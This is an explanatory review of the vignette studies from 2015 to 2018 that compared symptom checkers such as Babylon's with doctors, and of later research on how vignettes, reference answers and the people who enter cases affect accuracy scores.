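# Symptom checkers compared with doctors: the vignette studies of 2015 to 2018 and what they established

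## Symptom checkers and the studies that compared them with doctors

A symptom checker is a website or app that takes a layperson's symptoms and returns conditions that might explain them, advice on where to seek care, or both. Researchers mostly test these tools on vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. Between 2015 and 2018, four such studies started a dispute over how the tools compare with doctors. A group at Harvard Medical School ran two of them and found that doctors did far better. Babylon, a London company with its own symptom checker, ran the other two and reported that its software did about as well as doctors, or better.

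### What goes in and what comes out

Around 2015, symptom checkers collected symptoms in different ways. Isabel, one of the better performers in the Harvard tests, asked two or three questions and then let people type a complaint in their own words, such as "tummy ache". Other sites made users click through 20 questions, according to KFF Health News' *The App Will See You Now*. Medical schools, hospital systems, insurers and government agencies, including Britain's National Health Service (NHS), hosted these tools.

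A symptom checker's list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first, is what doctors call a differential diagnosis. Its advice on how urgently and where the patient should seek help is called triage. Studies usually sort triage advice into emergency care, non-emergency care (such as an appointment with a family doctor) and self-care at home. Advice that is more urgent than the case requires is called overtriage, and advice that is not urgent enough is called undertriage. Some tools give only a differential diagnosis and some only triage.

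Triage advice can matter more to the user than a diagnosis. Ateev Mehrotra, the senior author of the Harvard studies, gave the example of a patient with fever, headache, stiff neck and confusion in Harvard Gazette's *Self-diagnosis on Internet not always good practice* (2015). Such a patient needs to know to get to a hospital fast, and doctors there can work out whether the cause is meningitis or encephalitis. Babylon's earlier product, babylon check, gave only triage advice because, as Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016) argued in *Sorting out symptoms*, a list with deadly diseases on it can make people anxious without helping them. By 2018 the company's new system also displayed possible causes, although Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) added in a footnote to *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* that they were not claiming that it provides a diagnosis.

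Estimates of symptom checker use are large but imprecise. Mehrotra told KFF Health News that patients had used symptom checkers more than 100 million times in the previous year, and according to the same article, about a third of American adults use them. The Harvard Gazette reported hundreds of millions of uses a year. Middleton and colleagues cited a claim of 50 million uses a year for one commercial tool, iTriage, from a 2013 press release by the insurer Aetna. None of these figures shows how many users followed the advice.

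### Questions, points and red flags

Babylon published the designs of two different engines, which together cover much of how such software can work. The 2016 engine behind babylon check was based on the idea that triage is a sequence of questions and answers. A tree with a piece of advice at the end of each branch could represent these sequences, but it would soon become too large to manage. The company wanted sessions of 10 to 12 questions, and 12 yes-or-no questions make 4,096 branches.

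Middleton and colleagues used a graph instead. The user picks a body part and answers multiple-choice questions. An answer can lead to a follow-up question, raise or lower a running score, and add an "outcome" (a piece of advice ranked by urgency) to a list. It can also help set off a trigger, a rule that fires only when all its conditions hold, such as two particular symptoms, a score above one limit and an age below another. Triggers add outcomes or points, and "exempts" remove outcomes from the list. After the last question, the user sees the most urgent outcome that remains.

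Suppose a user reports chest pain that began after exercise. With invented points, that answer puts "manage at home" on the list and adds 2 points, and a later answer, shortness of breath, adds 3. Chest pain with shortness of breath is a red flag, a symptom or combination of symptoms that calls for emergency care whatever the cause. A trigger therefore adds "go to A&E" (accident and emergency, the British emergency department), an exempt removes "manage at home", and the 5 points no longer matter. Without the shortness of breath, there would be no red flag, and the score would help determine whether to advise the user to stay at home, see a pharmacist or see a general practitioner (GP), Britain's family doctor.

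The red flags came from established medical knowledge. Babylon's medical experts first set the points by intuition, and the team then adjusted them over repeated rounds of testing. An auditor can trace any piece of advice back to the answers and rules behind it, which was one of the company's stated requirements. But the score is a unitless measure of what the designers called "clinical worry", not the chance of any particular disease, so an engine of this kind cannot rank diseases by likelihood.

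### A network of probabilities

The 2018 engine was a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join causes to effects and every arrow has a probability. Medical programs of this kind, such as INTERNIST-1 and PATHFINDER, date back decades. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the 2018 paper, describes three layers: risk factors at the top, diseases in the middle and symptoms at the bottom. To work out how common each disease is, the company drew on published epidemiology, including the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates disease rates by age, sex and region. It asked several medical experts separately how often a disease produces a given symptom.

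A simplifying assumption called the "noisy-OR" keeps the number of estimates manageable. Under it, each disease produces a symptom independently of the others, and the symptom is absent only if every disease present fails to produce it. If influenza causes a cough in 80% of cases and asthma in 50%, a person with both has a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5) of not having a cough, and a 90% chance of having one. A symptom with ten possible causes needs about ten estimates, whereas a full table of combinations would have 1,024 rows.

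To rank diseases the engine applies Bayes' rule, which Richens, Lee and Johri (2019), in *Counterfactual diagnosis*, another paper from Babylon, state in this general form:

P(disease | symptoms) = P(symptoms | disease) × P(disease) / P(symptoms)

The left side is the probability of the disease given the symptoms. The right side multiplies how well the disease fits the symptoms by how common the disease is. The divisor is the same for every disease, so it does not affect their ranking.

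In this example, where all the numbers are invented, 1,000 people have chest pain and each has exactly one of three conditions (the real network allows several at once). A user reports chest pressure and sweating.

| Condition | People per 1,000 | Share of them with pressure and sweating | People with both | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 280 | 10% | 28 | 56% |
| Heart attack | 20 | 75% | 15 | 30% |
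| Strained muscle | 700 | 1% | 7 | 14% |

Of the thousand people, 50 would report both symptoms, and 15 of those 50 would be having a heart attack. The answers have raised the probability of a heart attack from 2% to 30%, but reflux still ranks first in the differential diagnosis because it is so much more common. The engine also uses these probabilities to choose the next question whose answer would do most to confirm or exclude the diseases under consideration.

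Triage takes a further step. For each possible piece of advice the engine multiplies the probability of each disease by the harm that the advice would do if the patient had that disease, and adds up the results. It then adds a charge that grows with the urgency of the advice, to discourage overtriage, and recommends whatever has the lowest total. Say that a heart attack does 100 units of harm if the patient stays at home, 80 if the patient sees a GP within the week and 10 if the patient goes straight to hospital. The other two conditions do no harm under any advice, and the charges are 0 for self-care, 1 for the GP and 8 for the hospital. The totals are:

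- self-care: 0.30 × 100 + 0 = 30
- GP within a week: 0.30 × 80 + 1 = 25
- emergency care: 0.30 × 10 + 8 = 11

Emergency care is the best option, even though reflux is the most likely condition. With these numbers, the advice changes from self-care to seeing a GP when the probability of a heart attack passes 5%, and to going to hospital when it passes 10%.

The advice therefore depends heavily on quantities that the user never sees. If the charge for emergency care is raised from 8 to 30, the same patient is advised to see a GP. Alternatively, if heart attacks account for 2 of the 1,000 people instead of 20, with strained muscles making up the difference, about 4% of people with the same two symptoms are having a heart attack, and the calculation favours staying at home. Babylon fitted its costs and charges to a mixture of simulated and real clinical cases. It also added red-flag rules on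 top of the network, which set the advice for certain combinations of symptoms regardless of the calculation. The full system chose among six levels of advice, from calling an ambulance down to self-care.

Richens and colleagues themselves pointed out a weakness in using Bayes' rule as a model of diagnosis. The rule gives the probability that a patient has a disease, which is not quite the probability that the disease is causing the symptoms. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such people, so the rule can give it a high probability, but it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms, and a good doctor would propose something like angina. A network is also limited to the diseases its builders include, and the 2018 version had no skin, pregnancy-related or children's conditions.

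### Why researchers test with vignettes

One of the 45 Harvard vignettes, which the group later reprinted in the appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, describes a 45-year-old man who has had sudden pain in his left flank for an hour. The pain runs down toward the groin, no position relieves it, and he is nauseated and vomiting. The vignette's reference answers, which a study counts as correct, are kidney stones for the diagnosis and emergency care for the level of care. Many papers call reference answers the "gold standard".

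In an ordinary clinic, nobody knows the correct diagnosis in advance. Razzaki and colleagues note that practices do not routinely measure doctors' diagnostic accuracy, and they cite error estimates ranging from 10–20% in autopsy studies to 44% in a study of doctors' confidence. To score an app on real patients, a researcher would first have to establish what was wrong with each one, which might require tests and take weeks. A vignette writer chooses the disease first and then describes a patient to match.

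Rare diseases are another reason to use vignettes. Finding ten patients with a condition that turns up once in 10,000 consultations would take around 100,000 consultations, whereas a doctor can write ten vignettes in an afternoon. A wrong answer does the most harm when a condition is rare and dangerous, so a test without such conditions would miss much of what people want to know. However, including them produces a mix of cases unlike any waiting room's, so Razzaki and colleagues warn against reading their results directly as real-world accuracy.

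Unlike a patient's illness, a vignette also stays the same from one test to the next. The Harvard group gave its 45 cases to 23 symptom checkers, then to 234 doctors, and years later, in a modified wording, to ChatGPT. Vignettes are also cheap and safe, because researchers don't have to recruit patients or risk harming them with bad advice. This convenience helps to explain why most later studies kept the 2015 procedure, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026). Tests on patients lagged behind. In 2022 Fraser, Cohan and colleagues wrote in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* that there was still little evidence on how accurate the tools are when patients with urgent conditions use them directly.

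### The four studies

*Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested only software. A year later, Hannah Semigran, Mehrotra and two new co-authors compared symptom checkers with doctors in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine* summarises the letter. Babylon's first study appeared between these two, in June 2016, and its second in June 2018.

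| Study | Employer or funder | Cases | Doctors | What the researchers scored | Result in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semigran and colleagues, 2015 | Harvard-led team; grant from the US National Institutes of Health | 45 | None (23 symptom checkers) | Diagnosis and triage | Correct condition first in 34% of evaluations |
| Semigran, Levine and colleagues, 2016 | Harvard Medical School, Brigham and Women's Hospital, Human Diagnosis Project | The same 45 | 234 physicians, mostly in internal medicine | Diagnosis | Correct condition first: doctors 72%, symptom checkers 34% |
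| Middleton and colleagues, 2016 | Babylon | 102 | 12 clinicians with at least four years' experience (also 17 nurses) | Triage and time taken | The app's triage matched the reference answer more often than the doctors' |
| Razzaki and colleagues, 2018 | Mostly Babylon; co-authors at Imperial College London, Stanford and a Yale-affiliated medical group | 100 | 7 GPs on temporary hire | Diagnosis and triage | Correct condition anywhere in the list: app 80%, doctors 84% on average |

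The systematic review *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* records a conflict of interest for Babylon's 2016 paper and none for the 2015 Harvard study. One of the 23 tools drew on Harvard Medical School's Family Health Guide, but none of the study's authors worked on that tool. The doctors in the 2016 letter answered on Human Dx, an online platform for solving vignettes, and the organisation behind it, the Human Diagnosis Project, was part of the research team. The organisation therefore had some interest in doctors doing well there, though a much smaller one than a company has when it grades its own product.

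Of the 234 physicians in the 2016 letter, 52% were residents or fellows, who are still in training, and 90% had trained in internal medicine, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Research* (2016). Seniority seems to have made little difference to accuracy, which was similar for interns, residents and fellows, and fully qualified attending physicians, according to AJMC's *Physicians outperform online symptom checkers in diagnosis accuracy*.

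The Harvard and Babylon studies shared some vignettes but gave doctors different tasks. Babylon ran 33 of the 45 Harvard vignettes through babylon check before its 2016 study and used the results in its final revisions. It also tested the 2018 system on 30 of the Harvard vignettes, alongside 100 of its own. On Human Dx, doctors read the whole case on a screen and typed in up to three diagnoses. In Babylon's studies, they had to question someone playing the patient, who revealed some facts only when asked. Razzaki and colleagues defended this set-up by arguing that the Harvard comparison was neither fair nor realistic, because its doctors did not have to get the story from the patient.

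## The test cases and how their correct answers were set

The two groups also got their patients in different ways. The Harvard team gathered existing cases, while Babylon had new ones written for it.

### The 45 Harvard cases

The Harvard sources included materials for teaching health professionals and a medical website with content from a panel of physicians, according to *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, a later study that reused the cases. The team chose 15 cases for each triage level. Semigran and colleagues give as examples a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) for emergency care, a middle-ear infection for non-emergency care, and a viral infection of the nose and throat for self-care. The set includes some of the most common conditions in outpatient clinics, but also tetanus, which is so rare in Britain that Babylon had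 left it out of its 2018 system.

Teaching cases come with a diagnosis but no urgency rating. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes how two physicians rated the urgency of each case separately and then discussed the cases they disagreed on.

Cases from teaching materials also tend to contain things that only a clinician would know. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) reprints one about a 30-year-old man whose right eye has been painful and swollen for a day. The eyelid hurts a little when pressed. He has had no injury, crusting or change in vision, has no history of allergies or eye trouble, and has not switched soaps or creams. A clinician examining him finds a tender, red spot in the middle of the lower lid, close to its edge, and an eyeball that looks normal. Those findings point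 to a stye.

A user at home has no examination findings to report. Without them, the case describes only a painful, swollen eye for one day, a sore lid, no injury and normal vision. It omits the tender spot, which was the best evidence for a stye rather than an infection spreading through the eyelid. It also omits the normal eyeball, which matters for triage because it makes waiting at home look safe. A real patient could look in a mirror and describe some of these findings, but the person testing an app has only the text.

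Another of the reprinted cases contains no examination findings beyond a temperature, but its medical vocabulary is a difficulty. It describes a 67-year-old woman with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition common in smokers, who has "worsening dyspnea", purulent sputum and a greater need for "rescue bronchodilator therapy". She would probably say that she is short of breath, is coughing up green phlegm and is using her inhaler more often.

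Most of the 45 cases include examination and test results. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* required these results, so it excluded 12 cases that had none. It also excluded three that had no single distinct diagnosis.

Later testers therefore edited the cases. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* simplified the language and removed references to clinical tests. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* had two physicians add missing details that the apps were likely to ask about, such as when the main complaint began or how bad the pain was. The information given to the apps has therefore sometimes differed between studies that report results on "the same 45 cases".

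### Babylon's cases

For Babylon's 2016 study, an expert employed by the company wrote 102 cases, and three clinicians set the reference triage by majority vote. A case that split the clinicians two to one therefore counted as much as a unanimous one.

Each of the 100 cases in the 2018 study simulated one condition from the list that the new system modelled, in a patient aged 16 or over. Razzaki and colleagues describe the writers as independent medical practitioners and name two who helped, Megan Mahoney of Stanford and Benjamin White of Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital. Mahoney is also an author of the paper. White also served as the study's judge and set the range of acceptable triage advice for each case. He didn't know which answers came from the software, but he was deciding what counted as a good answer to cases he had helped to write.

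These cases had a more elaborate format than Harvard's. The published example is a 35-year-old man with allergic rhinitis (hay fever), and it sorts his story by how the questioner can get at it:

| When the facts come out | What the patient reports |
|---|---|
| At the start | Sneezing and a stuffy nose |
| In answer to an open question | It happens every spring and can be worse after going outdoors; itchy eyes and a runny nose |
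| Only if asked directly | Occasional cough, itchy throat, frequent throat clearing, red eyes with a little mucus, feeling generally unwell; no fever, chills or trouble breathing; an antihistamine helps but makes him sleepy |

The sheet also gives his family and medical history, including childhood asthma. This format addresses a weakness of the Harvard cases. The writer has already specified that the man has no fever, so the person playing him doesn't have to guess. The format also tests whether a doctor or an app asks the right questions.

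### Textbook patients

The hay fever case also shows what critics dislike about vignettes. The man sneezes every spring, gets worse outdoors and has itchy eyes, which matches the textbook description almost exactly. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, critics object that the cases are idealised and unambiguous, and that nobody would consult an app about some of them. The paper's example is recurrent mouth ulcers, which may puzzle sufferers the first time but which they soon learn to recognise.

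Some evidence suggests that the Harvard cases are clear even without the examination findings. Jones and Jones (2022), in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, gave their program the history alone for 30 of the cases, and it put the correct condition first in 93%. That would be hard to do if the histories were ambiguous. But they were testing their own product on cases that had been public for years, so some of the score may reflect a good fit to these particular patients. The cases were not always clear to the doctors in the 2016 Harvard letter, who also had the history but no examination or test findings and put the correct condition first only 72% of the time.

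A related criticism is that the writer of a case starts from a known condition. Doctors and apps have to work in the opposite direction, from the story to the condition, as El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) point out in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*. A writer with gallstones in mind will mention the pain after a fatty meal and leave out an unrelated sore knee. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* tried to guard against this by using separate groups of GPs to write, enter and classify the cases. The writers deliberately included borderline presentations, and the doctors who classified the cases had not seen them before.

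### When doctors disagree about the answer

El-Osta and colleagues, at Imperial College London, measured how much the answers depend on which GPs give them. GPs affiliated with Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote 139 cases, each with up to three diagnoses ranked by likelihood and one level of triage. The researchers then sent the cases, without the answers, to three other GPs who had no connection with the app being tested.

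| | RCGP answers | GP 1 | GP 2 | GP 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 22 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Primary care | 85 | 72 | 86 | 41 |
| Urgent care | 32 | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| No triage given | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cases matching the RCGP's first diagnosis | – | 72 | 81 | 74 |

The third GP sent more than twice as many patients to urgent care as the RCGP's answers did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 for self-care, 0.44 for urgent care and 0.24 for primary care, and 0.35 for the first diagnosis.

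Some of the disagreement over triage came from the study's design. The RCGP group chose the level of care that suited the most likely diagnosis, while the three GPs were told to use the most severe diagnosis on their list. If a patient probably has indigestion but might be having a heart attack, the first rule can mean staying at home, while the second means calling an ambulance. But the difference in rules can't explain why the three GPs, who all followed the same rule, sent 45, 38 and 83 patients to urgent care.

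It does not affect the diagnoses either. These GPs read the cases without time pressure and still matched the RCGP's first diagnosis in only 52% to 58% of them. An app as good as the GPs would have scored little more than half, and a reader who saw only that score would think the app was poor.

The researchers then merged the two panels' answers into a consolidated set, ranking diagnoses by how many doctors had proposed them and basing triage on the most severe. They used both the original and consolidated answers to score Healthily, a symptom checker whose maker funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. Healthily's triage was right in 43.3% of evaluations against the original answers and 61.9% against the consolidated ones. Its first diagnosis counted as correct in 37.4% of evaluations against the original answers and 41.2% against the consolidated ones.

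The rise of almost 19 points without any change to the app is weaker evidence against vignettes than it looks, because the new reference answers probably account for something nearer 7 points than 19. In the scoring against the original answers, 127 of the 556 evaluations count as having no triage advice, compared with only 14 in the scoring against the new ones. Without those evaluations, the share of correct advice goes from 56% (241 of 429) to 63% (344 of 542). The new answers also hardly changed the balance of urgency, with 34 of the 139 cases now calling for urgent care instead of 32.

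El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for benchmarking symptom checkers, because another panel can always change the answers. The disagreement between their GPs is better evidence for this than the jump in Healthily's score. Yet doctors would also disagree about many real patients. A biopsy or scan may eventually show what was wrong with someone, but it can't show whether that person should have gone to hospital on the first evening, before anyone knew the diagnosis. Razzaki and colleagues found that their doctors disagreed considerably about triage at every level of urgency, so they had the judge set a minimum and a maximum for each case. A range is more forgiving than a single answer, although in their main analysis it still came from one person.

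### Patients from Reddit

A third of the cases in the Harvard set are emergencies, a far larger share than among the complaints people bring to an app. Kopka and colleagues see this as part of a larger problem, which they explain using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea of representative design: researchers should sample their test situations from the setting they want to draw conclusions about. Among real patients, symptoms, age and illness are correlated. Kopka and colleagues give the example of chest pain with shortness of breath, which most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. A writer who varies age and symptoms at will may create cases that rarely occur.

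Their alternative, the RepVig framework, takes descriptions from people who are deciding whether to seek care. In June 2023, the researchers downloaded two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. Removing duplicates and very long posts reduced the set from 8,794 to 5,388. The team drew posts at random and rejected any that only sought general information, needed a photograph, quoted blood values or described a problem that a doctor had already seen. They set quotas to match the symptoms that people enter into a symptom checker, such as five places for muscle and bone pain and one for chest pain. They went through 526 posts to fill 45 places. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise left the wording alone. Two physicians then set the triage level, much as in 2015.

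The team compared triage accuracy on these cases with accuracy on the Harvard ones:

| | Harvard cases | Reddit cases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 symptom checkers | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| 5 language models | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.4% |

The difference for laypeople was not statistically significant. The ranking of the apps changed a good deal, even on a score that accounts for the fact that some apps assessed only the easier cases. Drugs.com fell from first place to a tie for seventh, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to a tie for first.

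The apps did much better on the real descriptions than on the textbook cases, which is surprising if textbook cases are too easy. But the apps' two scores are only loosely comparable. Their scores on the Harvard cases came from data an earlier team collected in 2020, and the apps may have improved before the Reddit test began in October 2023. Two people also entered every Reddit case, and the researchers counted an app as correct if either person got the right advice, which can only raise the score.

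The language models allow a cleaner comparison because one person gave them both sets of cases with the same prompt on the same two days. Their overall accuracy was ten points higher on the Reddit set because of its mix of cases. They got a smaller share of the emergencies right than on the Harvard set, and their accuracy on self-care cases fell from 19% to 6%. But they mostly recommended a non-urgent appointment, which the reported percentages imply was correct for about 30 of the 45 Reddit cases, compared with 15 of the Harvard ones. The mix of cases can't explain the apps' improvement, because they improved at all three levels of urgency.

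Nobody examined the people who wrote the Reddit posts, so the physicians could judge how urgent a problem sounded, but the study has no confirmed diagnoses to test the apps against. When an app asks a question that a post doesn't answer, testers can't go back to the person who wrote the post.

For *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, researchers also used real cases, building vignettes from those reported to regulators for incorrect triage. Their symptom checker reached 91% accuracy. That score is impressive because these patients had already been triaged incorrectly once, but hindsight may have made the right answer clearer than it was at the time.

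Invented patients are still the most common test cases. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviewed 14 studies of symptom checkers' triage. Eight used fictitious vignettes written by medical professionals, three used real cases retrospectively, and three let patients enter their own symptoms.

### Dropping the uninformative cases

A second way to improve the test is to start with the existing cases and remove those that reveal little about who is good at triage. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (Kopka and Feufel, 2024) borrows two measures from test theory. "Item difficulty" is the share of test-takers who solve a case, so a high value means an easy case. "Item-total correlation" measures whether those who solve the case also tend to do well on the others.

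Suppose that four apps have solved 8, 6, 4 and 2 of ten other cases, and that each then tries four new ones:

| New case | App A (8 of 10) | App B (6 of 10) | App C (4 of 10) | App D (2 of 10) | Item difficulty | Item-total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0.5 | −0.89 |
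| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | none |

The better apps get Case 1 right more often than the worse ones. Case 2 doesn't help to rank them. The weaker apps do better than the stronger ones on Case 3, perhaps because its reference answer is wrong. Every app gets Case 4 wrong, so it can't distinguish between them and its correlation can't be calculated.

Kopka and Feufel applied these measures to the 45 Reddit cases, comparing each case with others at the same level of urgency. They removed any that nobody had solved and any with a negative correlation. Six cases failed for laypeople and six for apps, all because of negative correlations. To keep the mix of complaints roughly the same, they then cut each symptom group to about 60% of its size, retaining the cases with the highest correlations. This left 27 cases.

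Apps and laypeople need different sets of cases. Among the five cases of muscle and bone pain, the one with the highest correlation for laypeople was excluded from the set for apps, and the one with the highest correlation for apps was excluded from the set for laypeople. This complicates comparing software with humans, which requires the same cases for both. The method failed completely for language models. Nine of the cases went unsolved by all five models, and only six cases had a positive correlation.

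Kopka and Feufel judged the shorter sets by how closely scores on them tracked scores on all 45 cases. For average accuracy, the correlation was 0.846 among laypeople and 0.995 among apps. So 27 cases are enough to preserve the apps' relative standing almost perfectly. Their accuracy could still differ between the two sets, because every app could score ten points higher on the shorter one without changing the correlation. Some of the agreement is also automatic, since the 27 cases count towards both totals.

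Testers should not always discard a case that no app can solve. If doctors can solve it, removing it just makes the apps look better, so *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* allows testers to keep such cases.

### What invented cases can do

The Reddit set contained only two emergencies, and the refined version for apps kept one, which is a serious limitation for a test of safety. An app that misses a third of all emergencies has a 44% chance of getting two out of two right and appearing perfectly safe. With 15 emergencies, as in the Harvard set, its chance of a perfect score is about 0.2%. To find 15 emergencies on a forum, a researcher would have to read thousands of posts or abandon the natural mix of cases that made the forum attractive.

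Invented cases also allow experiments. A researcher can change the age of the patient with chest pain from 20 to 85 and see whether the advice changes, or add an unrelated symptom and see whether it causes an error. Despite their criticism, Kopka and colleagues recommend constructed vignettes for such questions. More recent methodological work also keeps vignettes as a first filter, before tests with users and patients.

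In the dispute between Harvard and Babylon, the most useful defence of the cases is that even a flawed set can still support a comparison. If a reference answer is wrong, doctors and software both lose a point, so the gap between them can be more reliable than either score. But this works only if the flaws don't favour one side. The Harvard cases may favour doctors, who learned medicine from materials much like those the cases were drawn from. Babylon's 2018 cases contained only conditions that its software already covered, which may favour the software.

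## Entering a written case into a symptom checker

A doctor can read a vignette directly, but a symptom checker usually needs someone to act as the patient. This person, the inputter, picks a starting complaint, finds it in the app, answers the questions that follow and writes down the result. Two inputters using the same vignette and app often get different results.

### From the page to the result

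The Harvard case of the 45-year-old man with sudden flank pain shows how this can happen. Many apps begin by asking for a chief complaint, the main problem that makes someone seek help. His could be the pain in his flank, the pain toward his groin or the vomiting. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* that some apps give this first entry more weight than later ones. It can also restrict the conditions that the app considers and the questions it asks. In their test, three people who chose freely all picked the same complaint in only 21 of 114 cases, even when synonyms counted as the same.

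The app then has to recognise the complaint. Meczner and colleagues worded 51 complaints in three ways each and had one person enter them in three apps. An app earned two points for finding the right symptom, one for a broader category ("abdominal pain" for "lower tummy pain") and none for a wrong symptom ("burning on passing urine" for "passing too much urine"). The apps earned between 53% and 68% of the possible points. These scores probably understate how well the apps recognise complaints in ordinary use, because the tester had to enter the exact words supplied, whereas most people would try another phrase if the first one failed.

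The symptom checker then asks questions, and it can ask more than a vignette of a few sentences can answer. In *Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Jungmann, Klan and colleagues, 2019), the symptom checker Ada asked an average of 34 questions per case. In *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, a study of heart attack cases, one of the eight tools averaged 43.

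Suppose an app has narrowed the cause of the man's pain to kidney stones or a strained muscle, rates the two as equally likely, and asks whether he has seen blood in his urine. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that 40 of every 50 people with stones would say yes, compared with 2 of every 50 people with a strain.

| Answer entered | People with stones who would give it | People with a strain who would give it | Probability of stones afterwards |
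|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| No | 10 | 48 | 17% |
| Not sure | – | – | 50% |

The vignette doesn't mention the patient's urine, so two people can read it correctly and still push the app toward different diagnoses. Someone who treats every unmentioned symptom as absent will push it toward the strained muscle, while a doctor who recognises the case and enters "yes" for the urine symptom will push it toward the right answer.

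Some symptom checkers attach separate advice to each diagnosis they list, so researchers have to decide which advice to record. The 2015 Harvard team recorded the most urgent. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, which repeated the test in 2020, used the advice attached to the first diagnosis. If the patient has kidney stones and an app lists a strained muscle (rest at home) above kidney stones (go to hospital), its triage is right under the Harvard rule and wrong under the later one. The change affected only three of the 22 apps in 2020, but they included WebMD, one of the best known.

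### Who does the typing

In 2015, one researcher entered all the cases, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*. The 2020 team used a research assistant with no clinical training and wrote rules in advance for questions the vignettes didn't answer.

For its 2016 study, Babylon hired professional actors to play the patients in front of doctors and nurses. The actors then entered the cases into babylon check, asking a supervising clinician whenever the vignette left them unsure. A medical expert later re-entered every case, and the app's triage accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.2% (from 90 to 92 of the 102 cases). Middleton and colleagues attribute the difference to the actors' input errors.

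A difference of only two cases is plausible, because the app's multiple-choice questions always included an option such as "none of these" and the actors had a clinician at hand. More than two cases may still have changed, with some changes cancelling others out. A bigger problem is that Babylon corrected for the actors' mistakes only in the app's results. Actors could also misreport a case to a doctor, and Middleton and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the doctors missed two emergencies, but nobody repeated the doctors' consultations with an ideal patient.

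In Babylon's 2018 study, GPs played the patients, and the critic Enrico Coiera later objected to the human operator's part in that test.

Researchers disagree about whether doctors should enter the cases. Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, argue that they should. In their view, the vignette stands in for the patient, and the tester only has to enter its information into the app. They argue that answers that don't match the vignette make the result a poor measure of the app, and that doctors are better at finding answers that match. Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues work for Avey, whose symptom checker came first in their study. They hid the correct diagnoses from the doctors who competed with it, but one of the three doctors who entered the cases had also been on the panel that reviewed them. A tester who knows or guesses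 the diagnosis can easily favour it when the vignette doesn't clearly answer one of the app's questions.

*Online Symptom Checkers* (Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2022) suggests that having several people without medical qualifications enter the cases may best represent the people who use these apps. They disagree about what counts as a "fever" or "severe pain". They also enter symptoms in different orders and sometimes leave some out, and either can change the outcome completely.

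Supporters of expert entry and supporters of lay entry want to measure different things. Expert entry comes closer to showing what the software can do with accurate information, while lay entry comes closer to showing what a user would get from it. But neither group is describing its own symptoms, and a layperson who has to guess whether an invented patient's cough is dry knows less than the patient would. Results from patients who enter their own symptoms are therefore a separate kind of evidence.

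### How much inputters differ

Meczner and colleagues measured the variation with 114 of the RCGP cases that El-Osta and colleagues had used. They filled three groups of three from a pool of fewer than nine outside testers, although nine lay inputters would have been ideal. They paid the testers by the hour and didn't tell them the real purpose. Everyone used Healthily's symptom checker. The first group interpreted the cases freely. The second received chief complaints that doctors had written in plain English. The third also had to decline every symptom that was not in the vignette, apart from synonyms and broader categories. If the vignette mentioned knee pain, for example, they could accept "pain in leg" but not "pain on walking".

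| Instructions | Agreement on top condition (kappa) | Agreement on triage (kappa) | Cases where all three got the same top condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free interpretation | 0.49 | 0.51 | 36 of 114 |
| Chief complaint supplied | 0.66 | 0.66 | 62 of 114 |
| Chief complaint supplied, strict rules for other symptoms | 0.72 | 0.71 | 73 of 114 |

Supplying the chief complaint accounted for most of the improvement. Some of it may have come from the app, because the groups used different versions, from June 2022, February 2023 and April 2023. When the free testers repeated the cases about six months later, each got the same top condition as before only about half the time.

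Under the strictest rules, the app's top condition was correct in 43.9% of cases for one tester, 50.9% for another and 57% for the third. If two of these testers had each tested a different app, their scores could have differed by 13 points even if the apps were identical. Stricter rules did not clearly raise accuracy, as the averages of the three groups did not differ significantly.

The logs show that even in the strict group, all three testers entered the vignette's information faithfully in only 35 of the 114 cases, and in 15 cases none of them did. This supports the study's criticism of the testers, although the people who wrote it worked for Healthily, which has a reason to blame testers because its app has scored poorly on vignettes.

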